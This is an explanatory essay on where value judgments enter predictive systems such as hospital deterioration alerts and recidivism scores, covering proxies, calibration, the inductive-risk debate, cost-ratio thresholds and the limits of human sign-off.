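# Value judgments inside predictive AI outputs and the limits of human sign-off

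## The parts of a predictive system and the person who approves its output

A predictive system is software that estimates the likelihood of an outcome that is not yet known, such as a patient getting worse overnight, a defendant returning for trial, or an applicant repaying a loan. Hospitals, courts, lenders and welfare agencies use these estimates when deciding whom to treat, detain, fund or investigate. For most of these systems, developers collect past cases with known outcomes, fit a statistical model to them, and apply the model to new cases.

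People who defend predictive systems often rely on two claims. The first is that the predictor, the part that outputs the estimate, is purely factual, so only its users judge what matters. The second is that the system stays under human control because a person approves its output before it affects anyone. These claims raise the questions of where value judgments enter a predictive system and whether a person's approval can govern them.

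### From old records to an alert

CHARTwatch is an early warning system that St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto introduced in the fall of 2020 on its general internal medicine ward, which has 78 beds and about 4,000 admissions a year. It picks out patients whose condition may be about to worsen, so that doctors and nurses can act sooner. *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes how the whole system works.

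The developers used the hospital's own records from April 2011 to December 2019, taking each patient's age, sex, laboratory results and vital signs, such as temperature and blood pressure. They divided each stay into six-hour windows. They also noted how long ago staff had last taken each measurement, so the model draws partly on what doctors and nurses thought worth checking.

Next the developers needed a label, the recorded outcome that a predictor learns to predict. *Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* defines deterioration as an acute worsening that substantially raises a patient's short-term risk of death or serious harm, but hospital databases have no field for this. The Toronto team instead used events that the database does record: death on the ward, or transfer to intensive care, to a small unit for sicker patients, or to palliative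 care. They then judged the finished model mainly on two outcomes, intensive care transfer and death in hospital. A transfer is a proxy, a measurable outcome used in place of the one that matters. It is imperfect because transfers also reflect clinicians' subjective judgment, staffing and how full the intensive care unit is, as *Early prediction of unplanned critical care transfers in children* points out about a similar tool.

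The team tried several kinds of model and chose one with two stages. The first turns the measurements in each window into a score. The second uses the change in that score since admission and since the previous window to calculate the final risk score. This model performed about as well as more complex ones and needed less computation. It now runs every hour.

To turn scores into actions, someone has to set a decision threshold, the score at or above which the system flags a case. CHARTwatch has two cutoffs, which sort patients into high, medium and low risk, and it sends alerts only for the high-risk group. Clinicians had told the developers to keep false alerts down and had recommended two false alerts for each true one, so about 33 percent of alerts would be correct. The developers aimed for 40 percent.

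The system sends each alert to the phones of the medical team and the nurse in charge. The message contains the patient's name, a statement that the patient "is high risk for transfer to ICU or death", and a link to a protocol. After an alert, the system sends no more about that patient for 48 hours, and since March 2022 it has sent no more than five alerts per patient. The ward gets between two and three alerts a day, for about 84 patients.

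Then a clinician accepts or dismisses the alert. The hospital asks staff to combine the prediction with their own judgment, and the protocol calls for checking vital signs every four hours. Staff did this after 65 percent of alerts in the first months and after 74 percent by early 2022. The remaining cases may include both overrides, which are human decisions that depart from the system's recommendation, and checks that a busy nurse never got to, but the figures do not separate the two. Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024) reports a 26 percent fall in unanticipated deaths after the launch. The hospital did not assign patients at random, so other changes on the ward may explain part of the fall.

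### Errors, base rate and calibration

Every alert, and every absence of one, has one of four outcomes. A true positive is a flagged patient who deteriorates, and a false positive, or false alarm, is a flagged patient who does not. A false negative, or missed case, is an unflagged patient who deteriorates, and a true negative is an unflagged patient who does not.

The balance among these four depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all cases in which the outcome happens. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six warning scores on 362,926 hospital stays in Connecticut's Yale New Haven system. In 4.6 percent of the stays, the patient went from a ward to intensive care or died on a ward. A hypothetical tool, used on 1,000 patients at that rate, might catch half of those who deteriorate and wrongly flag 5 percent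 of the rest.

| | Patient deteriorates | Patient does not |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 23 true positives | 48 false positives |
| No alert | 23 false negatives | 906 true negatives |

Of the 71 alerts, 23 are right, or about one in three, which is close to what the Toronto clinicians asked for. Among 1,000 patients in a healthier ward, where 1 percent deteriorate, the same tool catches 5 of the 10 who deteriorate and raises about 50 false alarms, so about one alert in eleven is right. In general, when the base rate *b* is small, false alarms soon outnumber correct alerts. The share of alerts that are right is *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)), where *s* is the share of deteriorating patients that the tool catches (its sensitivity) and *f* is the share of other patients that it wrongly flags.

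This effect occurs in real tools. In the comparison by Edelson and colleagues, the share of correct alerts ranged from 6.3 percent for the weakest score at a moderate threshold to 23.3 percent for the best score at a high one, or from about fifteen false alarms per correct alert to about three. CHARTwatch's target was for 40 percent of flagged patients to have one of the four events, but in use only 27 percent did. It rated 56 percent of the patients who had an event as high risk at some point. Nearly all the others had reached medium risk, which sends no message to anyone's phone.

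Once a tool is in use, false positives become harder to count. If an alert leads a doctor to change the treatment and the patient recovers, the record shows a flagged patient who did not deteriorate, just as it would after a false alarm. Pou-Prom and colleagues raise this as an obstacle to retraining their model, since a model trained on such records could stop flagging patients like those its alerts had helped.

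Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated predictor gives 500 patients a 20 percent risk, about 100 of them will deteriorate. Developers can check this with a calibration curve, which plots predicted risk against observed outcomes. *Evaluation of machine learning solutions in medicine* (Antoniou and Mamdani, 2021) mentions this method among others. Good calibration alone does not make a tool useful. A predictor that gave every patient in the Yale hospitals a risk of 4.6 percent would be perfectly calibrated on average, but nurses could not use it to choose whom to visit first.

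### A test for value judgments

For these systems, a value judgment is a choice on which people with the same evidence but different aims could reasonably differ. We can test any step between the records and the alert by asking whether people would still disagree about the choice if they all had the same evidence.

Whether someone entered a blood result correctly is a question of fact, so it fails the test. The Toronto records include a hemoglobin value of 1, against an average of 106, and a body temperature of 700 °C. Two people might disagree about whether the hemoglobin value was a typing error, but the laboratory's printout would settle the question, whatever either of them wanted for the patient. If the laboratory has thrown the printout away, they may never agree, but they are still disagreeing about a fact, because the printout would have settled it.

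Deciding how many false alarms are worth one caught case requires a value judgment. Suppose that a ward nurse and a patient's daughter both accept every number in the table above. The daughter might tolerate ten false alarms for each catch, while the nurse, who leaves other patients each time the phone goes off, might tolerate only two. They disagree about the cost ratio, which is how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. Part of their disagreement could still be factual, since staff start to ignore alerts at some volume and a good study could find that volume. But even with that study, they would still have to decide how much nursing time an earlier rescue is worth.

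The same model and data can yield very different alert thresholds, depending on the statistical rule used to choose one. *Determining a Clinically Applicable Cutoff in AI Algorithms for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a Korean study, applied several standard rules to a model that scores patients from 0 to 100, using data from 48,790 admissions. Choosing the point closest to perfect performance on a graph of events caught against false alarms gave a threshold of 14. Using the F1 score, which balances the share of alerts that are right against the share of events caught, gave 60. At 14 the model caught 80 percent of events and set off 21.1 alarms per 100 patient-days, while at 60 it caught 19 percent and set off 0.7. Each threshold is the best by its own rule, and the data don't determine which rule to use. The team preferred 29 because it kept alarms within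 a range they considered workable for staff. Several team members work for the company that developed the model, which is a reason for caution about their finding that it outperforms older scores. Their employment matters much less for the spread of thresholds, which comes from the choice of rule.

Medicine has long separated the probability of an outcome from its utility, a number for how good or bad the outcome is to someone. In *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024) trace this distinction to the decision analysts of the 1950s. They imagine a 14-year-old boy who is short but has no clear hormone deficiency, and ask whether he should have growth hormone. Experts disagree about the hormone level that counts as a deficiency, which explains some of the controversy. They think at least as much of it arises because each party weighs the risks and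 benefits differently. The boy may think that a chance of two extra centimeters is worth two years of daily injections, his doctor may not, and the insurer may disagree with both.

*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about courts and lenders, whose conflicting goals "are not resolved by more data". Such choices need not be arbitrary, because people can argue about a cost ratio well or badly, and some answers are indefensible. Almost everyone would think a hospital wrong to accept a hundred preventable deaths to spare its nurses one false alarm. The test identifies which choices need to be defended with reasons about aims as well as measurements.

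### Three roles for a person

"A human makes the final decision" can describe different jobs. In the first, a person decides using the score as one of several inputs. The Toronto doctor, for example, can examine the patient and read the chart as well as the alert.

In the second, the system recommends and a person must approve the output before it takes effect. This rule is called human sign-off. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (2020) describes a hospital program that comes close to it. Nurses working remotely reviewed the records of patients whom a model had flagged and reported the results to the hospitals' rapid-response teams.

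In the third, the person supervises a system that acts unless someone stops it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, and its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) treats this job separately. One part covers any system whose decisions or recommendations may affect people, and includes requirements such as training and a record of decisions. A further part applies only where operators have the authority to suspend the system or disregard its decisions. Under that part, operators need a cap on their workload and the power to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal.

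A single tool can put different people in different roles. Nobody signs off on a CHARTwatch alert before it goes out. A committee of doctors, nurses and a data scientist supervises the system by reviewing the totals, weekly at first and monthly later, and can change the rules. The doctor who receives the alert on their phone uses it as one input to a decision.

A person's role can also change without any change in the rules. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) uses the term "quasi-automation" for cases where a person formally makes the decision but is influenced by the system's recommendation. Its example is a tool that police in Durham, England, adopted in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say on custody or rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed the rating. The EDPS regards a process as automated in effect when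 a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, which is a form of automation bias. The Durham example is limited evidence of this, because an officer who weighs each case and usually agrees with a good tool can leave the same record as one who considers only the rating.

The three roles also differ in what reaches the person. A Toronto doctor can dismiss an alert but gets no message about a patient whose score fell just short of the threshold. The doctor also doesn't get to decide whether two false alarms are acceptable for each correct alert. Clinicians decided that while the developers were still building the tool. About 100 resident physicians a year are now trained to use it, and few of them can have had any part in setting that ratio.

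## Does a system that only reports probabilities make value judgments?

CHARTwatch alerts a doctor when a patient's score crosses a threshold that other people chose. Its developers could have omitted the threshold and shown each doctor only a probability, such as a 20 percent chance that the patient will need intensive care. Each doctor would then decide how many false alarms to accept for each patient saved, and the developers could claim to have supplied only facts. Philosophers of science debated this division of labor in the 1950s, with scientists as the ones supplying the probabilities.

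### How much evidence is enough

Writers used to argue that science involves value judgments because scientists choose which problems to study and bring their own preferences to their work. Their opponents replied that neither is part of the scientific method. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, found these arguments for value judgments weak and offered one about the method itself.

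The argument has three premises. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong the evidence has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. If all three are true, scientists make value judgments as scientists, not only as parents or citizens.

Rudner compares testing whether a drug is free of a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with testing whether a batch of belt buckles is sound. We would want much more confidence before passing the drug, because a mistake could kill someone. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, which is the risk of harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim on uncertain evidence.

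The same choice arises in ordinary statistics. Suppose researchers give dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product, to 100 rats, keep another 100 as controls, and find liver cancer in 25 of the dosed rats and 15 of the controls. If dioxin had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 4 percent of the time. Researchers who use the 5 percent significance level would conclude that dioxin causes cancer, while those who use the 1 percent level would not. The stricter level lowers the risk of regulating a harmless chemical but raises the risk of leaving a harmful one unregulated. Rudner quotes a statistics textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the usual levels.

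He did not claim that scientists notice they are making this judgment. Many pick 5 percent out of habit, but that choice still trades one error off against the other. He wondered how sure the Manhattan Project physicists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether any of them had asked the question that way.

### One probability for the doctor and the veterinarian

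Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that nobody can accept a hypothesis without judging how serious an error would be. He concluded that scientists should therefore not accept hypotheses at all.

Suppose a laboratory tests a sample of polio vaccine and finds no active virus. The whole batch is probably safe. A doctor wants to give it to children, and a veterinarian wants to give it to pet monkeys. The hypothesis that the batch contains no active virus is the same for both uses, so if the laboratory accepts or rejects it once for everyone, it may serve one of them badly. Always applying the strictest standard would not solve this, because it would keep the vaccine from monkeys that would be better off with it. Jeffrey proposed that the laboratory give both the same probability and let each decide.

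He illustrated this kind of decision with ice on a lake. A skater thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break. If an afternoon's skating is worth 1 and a soaking is worth −1, trying the ice scores (4 × 1) + (1 × −1) = 3. Staying ashore scores 0, so the skater should go. For a weak swimmer, a soaking might be worth −10. The sum becomes 4 − 10 = −6, so this person should stay ashore. Both can use the same 4 to 1 odds, and whoever measured the ice can report them without knowing who is asking.

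The makers of predictive software can use the same defense. Johnson's *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* sets it out for COMPAS, a program that scores US defendants on their risk of reoffending. A guide by its developer, Northpointe, divides the handling of a case into five steps: assessment, interpretation, planning, implementation and evaluation. The score is part of the first step, and practitioners carry out the rest. A judge might use the same score to decide on bail or who should get help to stay out of trouble. On this view, the people making those decisions are responsible for weighing the harm an error could do, as the doctor and the veterinarian are in the vaccine case.

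Jeffrey was more cautious about his proposal than people who rely on it today tend to be. He firmly concluded that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses, but he wrote only that "we seem to have been driven to" the view that they should supply probabilities, and he saw "great difficulties" with that view. It requires a satisfactory theory of how much a body of evidence supports a hypothesis, which he did not think anyone had. It also fits poorly with how scientists write, since the laws of electromagnetism appear in physics textbooks without probabilities attached.

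### Is stating a probability a way of accepting something?

Rudner anticipated the reply that scientists only assign probabilities to hypotheses. He argued that a scientist who reports that a hypothesis has probability *p* has accepted the further hypothesis that *p* is the right number, which also requires a judgment about how much evidence is enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses, though he considered Rudner's argument one of the strongest objections to his view.

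The philosopher Heather Douglas thinks this answer leads to an endless regress. If scientists may not accept that the probability is *p*, they can only give a probability that it is *p*, then a probability for that probability, and so on. Henschen, another philosopher, replies that the chain is short in practice. In the rat study, the final probability depends on some statistical assumptions, and the data behind it depend on how well the pathologists read the tissue samples and whether the two groups of rats were alike at the start. Researchers can attach rough probabilities to each of these and then stop.

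Henschen seems to be right that the regress need not be infinite, but someone still has to decide when to stop checking. A hospital that has tested a predictor on 10,000 patients could test it on 10,000 more, and whether that is worth the delay depends on what happens to patients if the probabilities are wrong and what happens to them while they wait. Rudner's rejoinder is therefore more convincing about the people who release a predictor than about the arithmetic behind each output. Calculating a probability of 20 percent doesn't require accepting anything, but developers who put the software on a ward have to accept that its probabilities are good enough to use.

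Douglas also extended the argument to earlier stages of research. Before anyone calculates a probability, pathologists must decide which tissue samples show cancer, and some are borderline. Suppose 20 dosed rats and 12 controls clearly have cancer, and another 10 dosed rats and 6 controls are borderline. Counting half of the borderline cases as cancer gives the counts of 25 and 15.

| How pathologists count borderline samples | Dosed rats with cancer | Control rats with cancer | How often chance alone would produce so large a gap |
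|---|---|---|---|
| None as cancer | 20 of 100 | 12 of 100 | About 6 percent |
| Half as cancer | 25 of 100 | 15 of 100 | About 4 percent |
| All as cancer | 30 of 100 | 18 of 100 | About 2 percent |

A pathologist has a reason to classify more borderline tissue samples as cancer if she worries most about missing a poison, and fewer if she worries most about needless regulation. Her choice changes the data used to calculate the probability that dioxin causes cancer. This is a more serious problem for Jeffrey than the regress, because the value judgment has already affected the probability he wants scientists to report.

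Henschen suggests reporting the whole range by counting all the borderline cases one way, then the other, and publishing both results. That works well for one doubtful step, but a predictor may have dozens, such as deciding how to fill in missing records and how far back the data should go, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Johnson cites Parker and Winsberg, who argue that in complex models the risks of error from early choices compound and pass into the final probabilities. A developer could report the range for the few choices that matter most, but would have to decide which those are.

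Douglas's other objection concerns responsibility. People treat scientists as authorities and act on their statements, so scientists ought to consider what would happen if they were wrong. Gerhard Schurz, who is closer to Jeffrey, thinks they can do this by giving conditional advice. If seismologists put the chance of a major earthquake at 5 percent, they can tell residents to leave if being caught indoors would be at least 20 times as bad as the trouble of leaving. The residents make that comparison. This seems a fair way to meet Douglas's concern when people have the time and knowledge to make it, but residents deciding whether to leave that night may not have them.

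Isaac Levi defended the neutrality of science differently. He agreed that scientists accept hypotheses, but distinguished deciding what to believe from deciding how to act. Someone who only wants the truth can set a high standard of proof out of caution, without asking who would gain or lose from an error. If the evidence falls short, the scientist suspends judgment rather than declaring the hypothesis false. Henschen's example is the discovery of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle. Physicists demanded a result so strong that chance alone would produce it about once in 3.5 million tries. They had reasons internal to physics, such as the risk that a false discovery would misdirect later research.

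Levi's distinction is plausible for particle physics but less so for a hospital or a court, because people don't build tools such as deterioration scores to satisfy their curiosity. A defender of predictive software also can't combine Levi's reply with Jeffrey's, because Levi thinks that scientists should decide which hypotheses to believe and Jeffrey thinks that they should not. Henschen claims only that critics have refuted neither reply, not that either is correct. Jeffrey's reply is the relevant one for systems that only report probabilities.

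### From hypotheses to trained models

Machine learning gives the dispute a new setting, since developers make many choices before a model produces its first probability. Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, examines these choices in tools that estimate whether someone will reoffend. Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, lists the stages at which Biddle finds value judgments:

- framing the problem
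- choosing data
- weighing accuracy against how easily people can understand the model
- choosing a definition of fairness
- choosing the form of the output
- deciding how much to disclose about the tool in use

Even when a system reports a probability instead of a verdict, people still have to decide how to frame the problem and which data to use. Both decisions affect the probability.

In *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, Karaca (2021) locates a value judgment in the training itself. The example is a bank that wants a model to sort loan applicants into low and high risk. The model can make two mistakes: rejecting someone who would have repaid, or accepting someone who will not. A bank that prizes security will consider wrongly accepting an applicant worse, while a bank that is eager to lend will consider wrongly rejecting one worse. If developers build these priorities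 into training, the same records produce different models for the two banks. Developers cannot tell from the records how bad each mistake is, so they have to ask what the bank wants.

Karaca concludes that this conflicts with Jeffrey's wish to keep social values out of scientific method. It does for the loan model, but that model outputs only "accept" or "reject", not probabilities. A defender of pure predictors could reply that developers should instead train a model to estimate each applicant's chance of repaying, and let each bank apply its own costs afterward. Karaca also grants part of Jeffrey's position. Once developers have chosen the test data and a measure of performance, how well the model fits those data is a factual matter, though whether the fit is good enough for the bank is not.

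Johnson makes the strongest claim of the four. She argues that even a superhuman engineer, with no self-interest and no employer to please, could not build a value-free algorithm for real use. One of her arguments is from inductive risk. A program that detects human shapes is acceptable at 70 percent accuracy if it only switches on office lights, but it should be nearly perfect if it steers a car around pedestrians.

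Her other argument starts from the fact that any finite set of data fits many rules. To choose among them, a learning program needs assumptions that the data do not supply, such as a preference for simple rules. Defenders of value-free science want to admit only epistemic values, which concern truth and knowledge, and they count simplicity as one. Johnson, building on the philosopher Helen Longino, denies that anyone can separate epistemic values from social ones. She argues that people may need social or ethical considerations to justify preferring one epistemic value to another, and that a value that looks purely epistemic can bring in social values when people apply it in an unequal society.

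Johnson's example of the second is the sleeping drug Ambien. US regulators approved it in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women, after trials that did not account for average sex differences in how the body processes it. About twenty years later, researchers found that women had been taking nearly twice the dose they should have, and many were still impaired when they drove the next morning. Johnson thinks a preference for simplicity led researchers to treat the male body as the standard.

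The case shows that an assumption can harm one group while seeming methodologically sound. It less clearly shows that truth and social values are inseparable, because whether women clear the drug more slowly is a factual question, and a researcher who cared only about accuracy would also have wanted the answer. The value judgment came earlier, in deciding which differences between patients were worth the effort of checking.

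Johnson considers Jeffrey's reply. A common objection to it is that real scientists do not hold precise probabilities as an ideal reasoner would, so in practice they end up accepting hypotheses. She concedes that software might come closer to the ideal, and she leaves open whether its probabilities could then escape inductive risk. Her main response is that even if they could, it would matter little, because most programs go on to classify people. That is true of the loan model and of many systems in use, but her response does not apply to a system that stops at a probability.

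### Values as causes and values as reasons

In a draft dated December 2025, Sterkenburg thinks that the step from "the data do not settle the choice" to "social values settle it" is too quick in some of these arguments. He sets aside inductive risk, which he notes philosophers generally consider the strongest argument of this kind, so his criticism does not defend Jeffrey's reply against Douglas.

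He first asks what makes a choice value-laden, and takes his answer from the philosopher Zina Ward. Values can cause a choice, or a choice can affect things that people value. Ward thinks such claims are trivial in the cases that matter here. People start research projects because they think them worthwhile, so values are among the causes of everything a project produces. And if an error would have consequences outside science, the choice that risks it obviously affects things people care about. St. Michael's Hospital built CHARTwatch because it wanted fewer patients to die. In the causal sense, every step is therefore value-laden, even correcting a body temperature of 700 °C, so the label doesn't distinguish one step from another.

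Values can also be reasons for a choice. Ward divides these into motivating reasons, which move a person to act, and justifying reasons, which count in favor of the choice whoever makes it. In her example, a politician who owns a nursing home company votes to expand health benefits for older people. The expected profit is his motivating reason, while the unfairness of current care could be a justifying one. A critic who claims that a step in building a predictor is value-laden in a way worth arguing about needs to show that values supply reasons for it. The test of differing aims also concerns reasons, so correcting the 700 °C reading still fails it.

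Sterkenburg applies this distinction to an early neural network that LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits. The network could not learn from examples without some assumptions about what digits look like. Its designers assumed that small local features, such as an edge or a curve, help to identify a shape, and that a feature useful in one part of an image will probably be useful in another. They had good reason to think these assumptions were true of images. Knowledge about shapes therefore settled much of the design that the data alone could not.

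Even so, Sterkenburg finds that the designers had other kinds of reasons for the choices they made to put the idea into practice. They took their digits from zip codes on mail in Buffalo, New York, and had to judge that these were representative enough. They could not train the network directly on its number of mistakes, because the training method needs a measure that changes smoothly, so they used the average squared error. This was convenient and worked, but the evidence did not single it out as the best choice. Sterkenburg concludes that designers have reasons of both kinds at once. He thinks that calling everything value-laden obscures the difference between a choice supported by knowledge of images and one that merely saves computing time.

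Scholars disagree about whether saving computing time is a value. Henschen treats practical and conventional reasons as separate from value judgments, while Sterkenburg reports that the philosopher Matthew Brown thinks such reasons raise the same problem as any other reason unrelated to truth. Brown has the better case by the test of differing aims, because two hospitals with the same evidence could reasonably disagree about whether a small gain in accuracy is worth a slower model. This is a choice about aims, even though it often matters too little to deserve much time.

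### What a neutral probability would need

Jeffrey's reply works well for the vaccine because the doctor and the veterinarian both want to know whether the batch contains active virus. It carries over to a predictive model only if the label the model is trained to predict is the outcome its users want to know about. If a court wants to know who will commit a violent crime and the model predicts who will be arrested, a judge cannot correct the mismatch by weighing the consequences differently, even if the predicted probability of arrest is accurate. Using a proxy need not be a mistake, but choosing one means deciding which differences from the real outcome are tolerable.

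The reply also depends on a neutral loss function, the formula that sets how heavily each prediction error counts in training or evaluation. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, many reasonable formulas would lead to the same probabilities. But real models are approximations, and when a model cannot be accurate for everyone, the formula affects whose estimates are further off. A doctor who sees only the final estimate of 20 percent cannot tell whether this patient is one of those people.

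Finally, the person who decides has to receive the probability in a form they can weigh for themselves. Jeffrey imagined rational agents who would combine the number with their own values. Johnson points to evidence that risk scores sway judges' rulings, often widening sentencing gaps between people from marginalized groups and others. Judges may also respond differently to a label such as "high risk" than to a percentage. CHARTwatch does not meet this condition either, because its alerts give the doctor no percentage to weigh.

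## Decision thresholds

If a score is calibrated, anyone who can say how bad false positives and false negatives are can calculate the best decision threshold. We can also work backward from any threshold in use to find how heavily the people using it must be weighing each error, even if they never discussed it.

### From two costs to one number

Suppose that a patient has a probability *p* of deteriorating. A false alarm costs C_FP, a miss costs C_FN, and correct decisions cost nothing. If the ward responds, it has a 1 − *p* chance of wasting its effort, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. If it does nothing, the expected cost is *p* × C_FN. Responding is better when

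*p* × C_FN > (1 − *p*) × C_FP

and solving for *p* gives the threshold:

t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

This formula depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, so nobody has to put a price on a life to use it. If a miss is *k* times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + *k*). A ratio of 9 gives a threshold of 0.10, and a ratio of 4 gives 0.20. Conversely, a threshold of *t* implies a ratio of (1 − *t*) / *t*.

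Under the formula, Jeffrey's first skater should stay ashore when the risk of the ice breaking reaches 0.5, and the weak swimmer should stay ashore when it reaches 1/11, or about 0.09.

Correct decisions usually involve some loss too. For example, a nurse spends time on a visit even when the alert is right. The formula still works if each loss is the difference between the wrong decision and the right one for that patient. In Schurz's earthquake example, leaving home has a loss of 1 and being caught indoors has a loss of 20. Staying when the earthquake comes is therefore 19 worse than leaving, and the threshold is 1 / (1 + 19), or 5 percent, as he said.

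*Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) traces the formula to medical papers that Pauker and Kassirer published in 1975 and 1980. The paper also mentions a US guideline that suggests considering preventive medication when a woman's five-year risk of invasive breast cancer exceeds 1.66 percent. By the formula, that threshold implies that failing to medicate a woman who will get cancer is about 59 times as bad as medicating one who will not.

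Many programs instead turn a probability into a yes or no at 0.5, often because that is the software's default. A threshold of 0.5 implies a cost ratio of 1, meaning that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. Ranking tools by accuracy, the share of cases they get right, makes the same assumption. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) applies this threshold to prostate cancer screening, where a miss can be fatal and needless treatment can cause erectile dysfunction. The paper counts the harm of treatment for everyone treated, so a threshold of 0.5 implies that erectile dysfunction is half as bad as death.

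### The choice between 0.10 and 0.30

An invented ward has 1,000 patients, of whom 100 will deteriorate. At a threshold of 0.10, the system flags 350 patients, catching 80 who will deteriorate and missing 20. At 0.30, it flags 120, catching 50 and missing 50. The table also shows the total harm from misses and false alarms, measured in false alarms, as judged by the nurse and the patient's daughter from the earlier example. The nurse would accept two false alarms for each patient caught, and the daughter would accept ten.

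| Rule | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Total cost for the nurse | Total cost for the daughter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.10 | 80 | 20 | 270 | 310 | 470 |
| Threshold of 0.30 | 50 | 50 | 70 | 170 | 570 |
| No alerts | 0 | 100 | 0 | 200 | 1,000 |

The lower threshold catches 30 more patients but also causes 200 more false alarms. It is better only for someone who thinks a miss is worse than about 6.7 false alarms (200/30), as the daughter does but the nurse does not. By the nurse's standard, the system at 0.10 is worse than no system, even though its predictions are as good as they are at 0.30.

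The figure of 6.7 agrees with the formula. The two rules differ only for the 230 patients who score between 0.10 and 0.30, of whom 30, or 13 percent, deteriorate. A cost ratio of 6.7 gives a threshold of 0.13, so someone with that ratio would be indifferent about flagging the whole group.

A cost ratio is different from the average number of false alarms per catch, though the two are easy to confuse. The Toronto clinicians who recommended two false alerts for each true one were describing an average. At a threshold of 0.10, the invented ward gets 270 false alarms for 80 catches, an average of 3.4 per catch. But patients who score just above 0.10 produce about nine false alarms for each catch, and staff who look only at the average could approve the threshold without noticing this.

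### Net benefit and decision curves

Net benefit combines catches and false alarms in one number. With *N* patients, it is

true positives / *N* − (false positives / *N*) × t / (1 − t)

The last factor is the inverse of the cost ratio, so it converts false alarms into an equivalent number of catches. At 0.10, nine false alarms cancel one catch. The 270 false alarms cancel 30 of the 80 catches, so the net benefit is 50 per 1,000 patients, or 0.05. For someone with that cost ratio, the system is worth as much as one that catches 50 patients and never raises a false alarm. At 0.30, each false alarm cancels 3/7 of a catch, so the 70 false alarms cancel 30 of the 50 catches, and the net benefit is 20 per 1,000 patients, or 0.02.

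These results do not show that 0.10 is the better threshold, because each threshold uses a different exchange rate between catches and false alarms. Net benefit is more useful for comparing policies at the same threshold. Flagging nobody always scores 0. At 0.10, flagging all 1,000 patients also scores 0, because the 900 false alarms offset the 100 catches. The system scores 0.05, which is better than both.

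A decision curve plots net benefit across a range of thresholds, with one line for the system, one for flagging everyone and one for flagging no one. Vickers and Elkin introduced the method in 2006. A hospital can find the threshold that reflects how it weighs false alarms against missed cases, and see whether the system does better there than flagging everyone or no one. If the curves of two systems cross, hospitals with thresholds on opposite sides of the crossing should buy different systems. Someone also has to decide which range of thresholds matters, and thresholds outside it get no weight. Flores and colleagues give 5 to 20 percent as an example of a relevant range for a decision such as whether to biopsy a lymph node.

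### When capacity sets the threshold

Sometimes the number of available staff sets the threshold, rather than a judgment about how bad each kind of error is. If a response team can visit only 120 of the 1,000 patients, it will visit those with the 120 highest scores, which puts the threshold at 0.30. Flores and colleagues call these top-K decisions, where K is the number of places, and give intensive care beds as an example. The system only has to rank patients correctly for this purpose, so its probabilities could all be double the true risk without changing who gets a visit. But a patient with a 25 percent risk might get a visit on a quiet day and not on a busy one, even though her illness and everyone's values are the same.

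The value judgment then lies mostly in the budget. Going from 120 visits to 350 would catch 30 more patients, with nearly eight extra visits for each. A hospital that won't pay for those visits has decided that the money does more good elsewhere. Jang and colleagues also took a staffing level as given when they preferred a threshold of 29 out of 100 because staff could handle the alarms. If false alarms lead to harmful treatment, even a hospital with free beds should not lower its threshold so far that flagging more people does more harm than good.

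### New equations for heart risk

American cardiologists recently had to choose new thresholds because their risk predictor had changed. Statins, which lower cholesterol, prevent some heart attacks and strokes but cause some cases of diabetes. From 2013, US guidelines used the pooled cohort equations, which estimate a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke, and recommended statins at a risk of 7.5 percent. The US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on preventive care, chose 10 percent. The MDedge opinion piece *did statin decision making just get harder* calls both thresholds arbitrary.

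In 2023 a group at the American Heart Association published new equations, called PREVENT, based on the records of more than 3 million adults. The old equations were based on about 25,000. The new estimates are generally 40 to 50 percent lower for the same person, because the old equations often overestimated risk. A statement published with PREVENT said that doctors could use it within the existing guidelines. But if the new estimates are right, keeping the 7.5 percent threshold would have raised the actual risk at which doctors recommend a statin by at least two thirds.

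Adopting PREVENT without changing the treatment thresholds would have changed treatment policy. Diao, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Projected Changes in Statin and Antihypertensive Therapy Eligibility With the AHA PREVENT*, estimated that 14.3 million fewer adults would be taking statins or have a recommendation to start. Over ten years, this would lead to about 77,000 more heart attacks and strokes and 57,800 fewer new cases of diabetes.

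The current guideline, published in March 2026, adopts PREVENT with lower thresholds, which Khan and Eaton summarize in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*. Under the guideline, doctors should recommend treatment at a ten-year risk of 5 percent or higher. At 3 to 5 percent, a statin is reasonable after a discussion with the patient. A statin is also reasonable for some people aged 30 to 59 with a ten-year risk below 3 percent, for instance those whose 30-year risk is at least 10 percent.

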